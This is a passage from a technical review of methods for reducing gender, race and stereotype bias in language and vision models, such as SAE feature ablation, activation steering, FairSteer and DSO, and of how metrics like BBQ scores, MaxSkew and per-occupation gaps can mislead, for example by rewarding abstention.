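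SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the most influential ones. This left 67 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 46 for Google's Gemma-2 2B.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
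3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final linear classifier on the same biased data, with those features still at zero.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these four groups. They also report how often the classifier predicted "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. The gaps below are calculated from this share, which in a balanced set equals one half plus half the average true-positive-rate gap. A positive gap favours male professors and female nurses.

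| | Pythia accuracy | Pythia worst group | Pythia gap | Gemma accuracy | Gemma worst group | Gemma gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 24.4% | 75 | 67.7% | 18.2% | 64 |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 8 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 3 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 4 | 95.0% | 92.9% | 5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | −1 | 95.0% | 93.1% | 1 |

Zeroing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. With retraining, SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining was essential for Gemma, because ablation alone nearly removed the gap but left one group's accuracy at 50%.

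### What a balanced test set leaves out

The four accuracies behind these figures are true-positive rates, so they also apply to another population if the biographies within each of the four groups are similar. Most other statistics don't carry over. Half of the men and half of the women in the balanced test set are professors, which removes the difference in base rates that causes the group criteria to conflict.

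Suppose an edited classifier is right 93% of the time in all four groups. On the balanced set, it labels half of each gender as professors, and 93% of those labels are correct for each gender. In a population where 90% of the men and 10% of the women are professors, the classifier still satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity because it labels 84.4% of the men and 15.6% of the women as professors. The label is also correct for 99% of the men who receive it but only 60% of the women who do.

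Overall accuracy depends on the population too. The unedited Pythia classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining changed these figures to about 95% and 91%. If more than 94% of the people in a population fitted the stereotype, the unedited classifier would be more accurate. An employer who used SHIFT with retraining on such a population would improve equal opportunity but reduce accuracy, a trade-off that does not appear on the balanced test set.

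### Is the task too easy?

Gender is easy to detect in these biographies because they contain words such as "she" and "his". Other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment but zeroed only the 10 of the 55 chosen features that are in the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. Accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, nearly as good as when all 55 were zeroed. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy and 58.5% worst-group accuracy.

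They also tried deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data, without using an SAE. A classifier trained on the model's first layer then reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the later layer used in the original experiment, accuracy was only 86.5%. They concluded that the task is a poor test of SHIFT, but did not conclude that SHIFT fails.

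A reasonable defence of SHIFT is that Marks and colleagues designed it for cases where nobody knows which unwanted signal a classifier has learned, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem. But this experiment gives little evidence of that advantage, since anyone who read a few of the biographies would notice the pronouns.

Deleting words is less effective on the full dataset. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the biographies, a classifier based on word vectors still had a correlation of 0.71 between a profession's gap and its share of women. Nullspace projection reduced this correlation from 0.90 to 0.43 in a similar classifier, even with names and pronouns left in. With 28 professions, many other words carry information about gender, so the full dataset is a harder test than nurses and professors alone.

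### Searching for faces

Image search gives a different kind of group statistic. A user types a description, a model such as CLIP ranks the photographs, and researchers compare the gender mix of the top results with the mix in the whole collection. For gender a, the skew is

skew_a = ln( share of a in the results / share of a in the collection ).

MaxSkew is the larger of the two genders' values. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm also equals the chance that a photograph of gender a appears in the results, divided by the chance for all photographs. A MaxSkew of zero therefore means demographic parity in who appears. At 0.29, the favoured gender's share of the results is about 34% larger than its share of the collection.

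Bărbălau and colleagues also used this measure to compare zeroing SAE features with their own edit, which removes a single direction built from the SAE's encoder weights. They tested both on CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour. Worst-group AUROC measures how well the model can still do this for the group on which it performs worst.

| Edit | MaxSkew | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
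| None | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Zero the SAE features and rebuild the vector | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Remove one direction | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Remove one direction, with adjusted encoder weights | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Adjusting the encoder weights before calculating the direction almost fully preserved classification, but it lost about 44% of the reduction in skew. All three edits used the features whose values differed most between photographs of men and of women. Bărbălau and colleagues also tried instead choosing features by their weights in a linear gender classifier and zeroing them, which they describe as the regular way to use an SAE. This edit was meant to remove gender bias, but it roughly doubled MaxSkew, to 0.574.

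They report that their method improves on regular SAE debiasing by a factor of 3.2, measured by the divergence between the gender mix of the results and that of the collection. This figure overstates the benefit, because regular SAE debiasing did worse than no edit. Compared with no edit, the version with adjusted weights reduced the divergence by 30% and MaxSkew by 11%. Combining it with BendVLM, which edits the text query, worked much better, lowering MaxSkew to 0.115, compared with 0.180 for BendVLM alone.

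Lowering skew can make a search less accurate. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of women and men, and 20% of the women and 5% of the men are blond. The results of a perfect search for blond people would be 80% women and have a MaxSkew of 0.47. Reducing the skew to zero would require leaving out blond women or including men who aren't blond. The reported measures do not include true-positive rates for men and women, so they cannot show whether the edits corrected errors or introduced them.

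### Which criteria recent studies measure

Two studies from 2026 report both demographic parity and true-positive-rate gaps after nonlinear erasure. Akbari and colleagues found that both gaps shrank as they erased dialect from representations of tweets, and that a DeepSeek model kept more accuracy than BERT at any given gap size. On the same task, Simai and colleagues reached about 69% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of about 3 points, compared with about 67% for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method on BERT. They caution that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee", because a protected attribute can be entangled with information the task needs.

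Results for linear erasure remain uneven. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tests an edit fitted to users' written profiles, without group labels, on data from four Stack Exchange sites. With groups based on display names, the edit reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 4.5 points to 2.6 on Stack Overflow but increased it from 6.0 to 7.3 on Super User. On the English-language site, the edit reduced the gap from 10.2 points to 7.6, but a randomised version also reduced it to 8.3, so much of that improvement may be unrelated to the concept. Few of the other studies include such a control.

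None of the studies of biographies, tweets or faces discussed here measures calibration. Researchers could easily check it on the biographies by taking everyone to whom a classifier gives a 70% chance of being a surgeon and seeing whether 70% of the women and 70% of the men are surgeons. The omission matters because women and men have different base rates in most professions. When base rates differ, no linear score computed from LEACE's output can be calibrated for both groups, so an edit that narrows the true-positive-rate gap may make the classifier's probabilities less accurate for one gender or both.

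## Experiments on stereotype tests

Some tests of concept interventions use questions instead of applicants or biographies. The facts don't determine the answer to these questions, but a stereotype suggests one. The tests measure how often the model picks each group.

### What the tests measure

The best-known stereotype test is *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (2021), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues. It contains 58,492 questions built from templates, each inspired by a documented stereotype. In one example, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have arranged a meeting, and the model is asked who forgot about it. It can choose the older person, the younger person or "not enough information". The ambiguous version doesn't identify who forgot, so the correct answer is "not enough information". The disambiguated version adds that fact.

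Let B be the share of answers that fit the stereotype (here, that older people are forgetful) and C the share that go against it. The score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2B/(B + C) − 1).

Every definite answer to an ambiguous question is wrong, so 1 − accuracy is B + C, and the score simplifies to B − C. The score for disambiguated questions is (B − C)/(B + C), which excludes abstentions.

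Other tests require a model to choose between two people. For example, a model is shown photographs of a man and a woman who are both doctors and must pick which one is the doctor. An unbiased model should pick each of them half the time. In pronoun tests, the model must pick which of two people "she" refers to in a sentence where it could be either.

These scores are closely related to the group criteria. Each BBQ question contains one member of each group, so B − C is the difference between how often the model picks the older person as the forgetful one and how often it picks the younger person, which is a demographic parity gap in the test's population. Disambiguated questions also have a true outcome. If each group is the right answer equally often and the model never abstains, the score equals the gap in true-positive rates. A model that is right in 95% of the cases where the older person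 forgot, and in 85% of the cases where the younger person did, scores 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10.

Stereotype tests differ from group fairness criteria mainly in the population they cover. An ambiguous question gives the same evidence about both people, just as a name-swap test uses the same CV twice, so the result doesn't reflect differences between real groups. A model can also get a bias score of zero by abstaining, which an employer with a post to fill cannot do. Studies often average the score over many stereotypes, so opposite biases can cancel out.

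### Steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how SAE features affect a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with each of 29 features related to social biases and political views, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

The experiments used steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on two knowledge tests changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

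Features did not always have the effects that their labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the BBQ score for gender identity by 10%. It also raised the score for age by 13%, although the label does not mention age. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes how this feature changed the completion of a sentence about a nurse. The unsteered model offered versions with "he" and with "she". At a factor of 5, it used only "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. Anthropic points out that the labels describe the texts in which a feature is active, which need not match the effect of turning it up.

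Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy somewhat.

Neither feature represents a group. They may make the model more cautious about everyone, and so more likely to choose "not enough information". Anthropic reported bias scores and accuracy but not the rate of abstention, so it is unclear whether the model became more cautious or stereotyped less. Durmus and colleagues found that simple prompts also shifted the model's answers about abortion and immigration, and that prompts aimed at one topic affected answers on the other much as steering did.

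### Detecting bias before steering

Anthropic's method changes every input. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, steer only when they detect a problem. Their method has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to tell from the activation at the last token whether the model is about to give a stereotyped answer.
2. Take 110 ambiguous BBQ questions and write each one twice, once followed by the stereotyped answer and once by "not enough information" or similar. The average difference between the activations gives the steering vector.
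3. On a new input, add the vector at one middle layer if the classifier detects bias, and otherwise do nothing.

The table shows the results on BBQ without worked examples in the prompt. The bias scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Ambiguous score, before → after | Disambiguated score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.2% → 46.3% | 2.4 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 2.1 |
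| Llama-2 13B | 48.6% → 74.0% | 5.9 → −0.8 | 2.9 → 0.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.0% → 90.2% | 13.6 → 1.5 | 2.5 → 2.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% → 65.4% | 6.8 → 1.5 | 5.9 → 5.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7% → 77.7% | 5.0 → 0.1 | 3.6 → 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% → 73.4% | 10.3 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 5.0 |

MMLU scores fell by at most 0.4 points, so general ability barely declined. But the classifier's training data came from the same 58,492 questions used in the test, so the BBQ figures are probably too favorable.

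The pattern in the table also suggests that the vector mainly makes the model abstain. The ambiguous score fell by more than half in every model, while the disambiguated score, which leaves out abstentions, fell by less than a third in five of the six. This is expected, because the "unbiased" half of every pair used to build the vector ends in an abstention. Vectors fitted separately to age, religion, race and the other categories were almost parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.9. Li, Fan and colleagues infer from this that models represent fairness in much the same way across categories. A simpler explanation is that all the vectors contain the same shift from naming a person to declining to answer.

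Results on other tests fit this reading. On UNQOVER, another set of questions without enough information to answer them, accuracy rose by 8 to 37 points. CrowS-Pairs, which has no option to abstain, compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. The share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence was more probable fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, from about 70%.

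Much of the improvement on BBQ is real, because abstaining is the right answer to an ambiguous question. When Li, Fan and colleagues steered every input without using the classifier, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell to 62.2%, below the unsteered model's. But its score on ambiguous questions was even better, at 0.7, so anyone using that score alone would have chosen the worse version.

### Less bias or fewer answers?

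Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *Beyond Bias Scores*. They write the ambiguous score as the share of questions the model answers, multiplied by the excess of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers among them. An edit can lower the score by changing either factor.

The experiments edited each activation v with the formula v′ = v − α⟨v,u⟩u, where u is the unit vector along the average difference between activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary ablation. Many of the results use α = 8, a severe edit that turns a component of 1 along u into −7.

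In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in only eight, by 0.020 on average. For questions about religion, the ambiguous score hardly changed, from 0.075 to 0.072. But the share of these questions that the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, and among those it answered, the excess of stereotyped answers grew from about 9% to 15%.

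The model also abstained on disambiguated questions, where the text contained the answer. Across six categories, the edit changed the answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of these questions, nearly the same share as for ambiguous questions (23.1%). Accuracy on disambiguated religion questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

Some improvements on BBQ reflect a change in the model's preference rather than abstention. In Llama-3.2 3B, the same kind of edit left the ambiguous score unchanged and lowered the disambiguated score in all six categories tested. Abstention explained more than half of the change in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings. Readers can't tell which case applies from a method's description, so a study has to report how often the model answers.

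The choice of direction caused part of the problem. Li, Song and colleagues also calculated which direction in the activations would most change the balance between the two groups' answers without, to a first approximation, affecting the unknown option. In Qwen2.5-7B, the usual direction, a difference of averages, was almost perpendicular to this new one. Removing the new direction changed the abstention rate by only 0.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the usual one, and reduced the preference for stereotyped answers about four times as much. Directions calculated without the requirement to leave the unknown option alone did about as well. In Llama-3.2 3B, where the usual direction already worked, the new one did worse.

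### Distance from a reference distribution

Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2 9B lists of eight professions instead of an ambiguous question, and asked it to write a gender, a race or a level of education beside each profession. They measured the KL divergence between the distribution of labels for each profession and a reference distribution. The reference is an even split for gender and race, and the actual distribution in American labour statistics for education.

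The choice of reference distribution determines what counts as bias. Suppose that 90% of nurses are women and a model labels 90% of nurses female. The distance of its labels from the real distribution is zero, but their distance from an even split is 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms). An even split for every profession resembles demographic parity because the labels would not depend on the job. But the test contains no people, so it has no selection rates or error rates to compare.

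Shan and Mueller ablated 100 SAE features per layer, using either attribution or correlation to choose them. Attribution selects the features that contribute most to the model's answer, while correlation selects those most active when a particular demographic label is present. For gender and race, the features in the table come from a separate task in which the model labelled people's names.

| Label | No edit | Attribution features ablated | Correlation features ablated |
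|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Race | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Education | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

Ablating the attribution features reduced the distance by 6% for gender and 34% for race, but increased it by 75% for education. Ablating the correlation features increased the distance for race and reduced it for education. For race, ablating the features that both methods had picked nearly doubled the distance, to 1.784.

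The increase for education came from what Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Ablation removed the features that distinguish one profession from another, which the task needed, so the model defaulted to the most common answer. Before the ablation, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it assigned them a bachelor's every time. Counsellors, most of whom had been assigned a master's, mostly got a bachelor's too.

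The result for gender is weaker than it looks. Each of the 41 professions appeared only eight times, and most of their scores stayed the same. The distance fell by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors and by 0.59 for cooks. A fall of 0.54 is exactly what occurs when the labels go from eight men and no women to seven men and one woman, or the reverse. These three professions account for nearly all of the 6% reduction, so it may amount to about three changed answers out of 328.

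The race ablations had larger but uneven effects. Labels for engineers and sheriffs moved much closer to an even split, while those for janitors and carpenters moved further away. When the prompt asked for the label before the profession instead of after it, all the race ablations increased racial bias. Ablating features from the task that matched races to professions left only 74% of labels valid on average, and the distance excludes invalid labels.

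Better evidence on gender comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun doesn't match the occupation's majority gender. Ablating attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the rest stayed at about 83%. This test compares error rates on questions with right answers, so it is closer to equalized odds than the profession lists are. But all the ways of choosing features gave almost the same improvement, so the choice may not have mattered.

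### How opposite biases cancel

Averages over occupations can hide a bias completely. Suppose a model has to choose between an equally qualified man and woman in each of 100 pairs of doctors and 100 pairs of nurses. A choice is pro-stereotypical if the model picks the male doctor or the female nurse. The table compares a model that favours men in both occupations with one that follows the stereotype.

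| | Favours men | Follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Men chosen as doctors | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Men chosen as nurses | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Pro- minus anti-stereotypical choices, doctors | +60 points | +60 points |
| Pro- minus anti-stereotypical choices, nurses | −60 points | +60 points |
| Average of the two gaps | 0 | 60 points |
| Average size of the two gaps | 60 points | 60 points |
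| Men's selection rate minus women's, all jobs | 60 points | 0 |

The model that favours men has an average stereotype gap of zero, because its bias against female doctors cancels its bias against female nurses. The model that follows the stereotype satisfies demographic parity across all jobs, because it rejects as many male nurses as female doctors. Only the average absolute gap reveals both biases.

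*DSO* (Direct Steering Optimization), by researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, reports both averages. For an occupation o, let

Δ(o) = Pr(pro-stereotypical choice) − Pr(anti-stereotypical choice).

The overall stereotype gap is the average of Δ(o), weighted by how often each occupation occurs. The per-occupation gap is the unweighted average of |Δ(o)|. If the model always chooses someone, |Δ(o)| is the demographic parity gap for occupation o, since every pair contains one man and one woman.

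In real models, opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel out in the overall figure. When shown pairs of photographs and asked whom to hire, Gemma-3 12B had an overall gap of 0.8% but a per-occupation gap of 36.7%.

The overall gap can also make an edit look successful when the gaps within occupations have grown. Contrastive steering adds the average difference between activations for pro- and anti-stereotypical examples to the model's activations. In a test where Gemma-3 12B had to identify the person with a given occupation, this cut the overall gap from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the per-occupation gap from 26.5% to 30.9%. Adding the same vector to every input tends to push all occupations the same way, including those where the model already leans against the stereotype. For example, if the gap is +80 points in one occupation and −10 in two others, lowering each by 10 points halves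 the average from 20 to 10 but raises the average absolute size from 33 to 37.

The increase of 4.4 points is less than twice its standard error, so on its own it could be chance. In the hiring task, contrastive steering raised Gemma-3 12B's per-occupation gap from 36.7% to 65.4%, which is too large an increase to be chance.

### Training an edit on a group statistic

DSO sets out to reduce the per-occupation gap directly. It edits the outputs of a model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations between its main computations:

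h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b).

The vectors a and b rescale and shift each coordinate separately (⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate), and λ sets the strength. Both vectors stay fixed after training, but users can adjust λ. The same formula applies to every input and needs no gender labels.

The per-occupation gap is measured over many answers, but reinforcement learning normally rewards one answer at a time. *DSO* solves this problem by checking, for each occupation, whether the current model's choices are mostly pro-stereotypical or mostly anti-stereotypical. An answer of the majority kind then gets a reward of −1, and any other answer gets +1.

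For the doctors in the example, 80 of 100 choices are pro-stereotypical. Those 80 earn −1 each and the other 20 earn +1, so the average reward is −0.6, the negative of the gap. In general, if a share p of the answers is pro-stereotypical and p is above one half, the average reward is

−p + (1 − p) = −(2p − 1) = −|Δ(o)|.

If p is below one half, the signs swap and the result is the same. If the model starts to favour female doctors during training, the majority changes and the reward pushes the model back towards an even split. No single answer is fair or unfair in itself, so choosing a male doctor earns −1 or +1 depending on what the model chooses for the other pairs.

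*DSO* includes a theorem that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the per-occupation gap, provided every occupation has the same number of examples. The condition is needed because the average reward gives common occupations more weight. If the data had 900 doctor pairs with no gap and 100 nurse pairs with a 60-point gap, the per-occupation gap would average 30 points, but the average reward would be −0.06, so training would put little weight on closing the gap for nurses.

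The proof also assumes that every answer is either pro- or anti-stereotypical. If the model can reply "I don't know", the reward as written gives that reply +1 because it does not match the majority. A model that always abstained would earn +1 on average, while a perfectly balanced model that always answered would earn 0. The reward can therefore favour abstaining over giving balanced answers.

The results on a pronoun task are consistent with this. In the language model Qwen2.5-3B, DSO at full strength cut the per-occupation gap from 60.4% to 5.9%. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "don't know" replies rose from 13.6% to 45.6%. Reported accuracy rose from 88.5% to 99.7%, but that can only refer to the questions the model answered. Correct answers as a share of all questions fell from about 76% to 54%. The reward may not be the only cause of the added "don't know" replies, since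 contrastive steering also raised their share in this model, to 30.9%. The drop in correct answers was much smaller in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, from about 87% to 82% of all questions, while the per-occupation gap fell from 53.5% to 6.6%.

### Parity and accuracy in DSO's image tests

The main experiments used models that take both images and text. For training, the researchers used 600 ambiguous examples, in which the man and the woman had the same occupation. They measured accuracy on pairs with different occupations, where only one person was the right choice. The last column shows results on MMMU, a general test of reasoning about images and text.

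| Model and edit | Per-occupation gap | Overall gap | Accuracy | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B VL, no edit | 25.8% | 18.0% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Contrastive steering | 28.5% | 22.4% | 96.5% | 42.9% |
| DSO, λ = 0.2 | 15.4% | 6.6% | 95.7% | 44.9% |
| DSO, λ = 1 | 8.7% | 0.1% | 80.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, no edit | 26.5% | 18.3% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Contrastive steering | 30.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 36.3% |
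| DSO, λ = 1 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 95.4% | 47.3% |

At full strength, DSO cut the per-occupation gap in Qwen2.5-7B VL by two thirds, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. A weaker edit achieved much of that reduction with little loss of accuracy. Gemma-3 12B lost no accuracy on this test, but on a second set of photographs its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 72.5% as the gap fell from 35.0% to 19.6%. When Qwen2.5-7B VL was asked whom to hire, the gap fell from 23.9% to 9.1% and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The loss of accuracy therefore varied a great deal with the model, the photographs and the question.

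An average per-occupation gap of 8.7% may be closer to parity than it sounds, because the average ignores the sign of each gap, so chance differences do not cancel. With 100 pairs per occupation, a model that chose at random would have an average gap of about 8%.

A model could also pass the test by choosing at random or, because the researchers randomised the order of the photographs, by always choosing the person on the left. Either rule would give equal selection rates in every occupation but only 50% accuracy. DSO seems to have done more than this. If it had only made Qwen2.5-7B VL choose without regard to the pictures in a random 35% of cases, accuracy would have fallen to about 80%, but the per-occupation gap only to about 17%.

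*DSO* also proves that the average change in an ability score between 0 and 1 is at most ½√(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between the edited model's outputs and the original's. A divergence of 0.02 would allow a change of at most 0.1. But the researchers did not enforce a limit on the divergence during training, and in some runs it reached as high as 64, which is too large for the theorem to rule out any change in the score. In practice, users have to choose λ by measuring the loss of ability.

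The reward is computed only on pairs in which both people have the occupation, so it does not protect true-positive rates on other pairs. The accuracy test could measure those rates because it has a right answer for every pair, but the researchers report one accuracy figure for men and women together. The 16.5 points that Qwen2.5-7B VL lost might come equally from male and female doctors it no longer recognised, or mostly from one group. In the second case, an edit that equalised selection rates could still fail equal opportunity.
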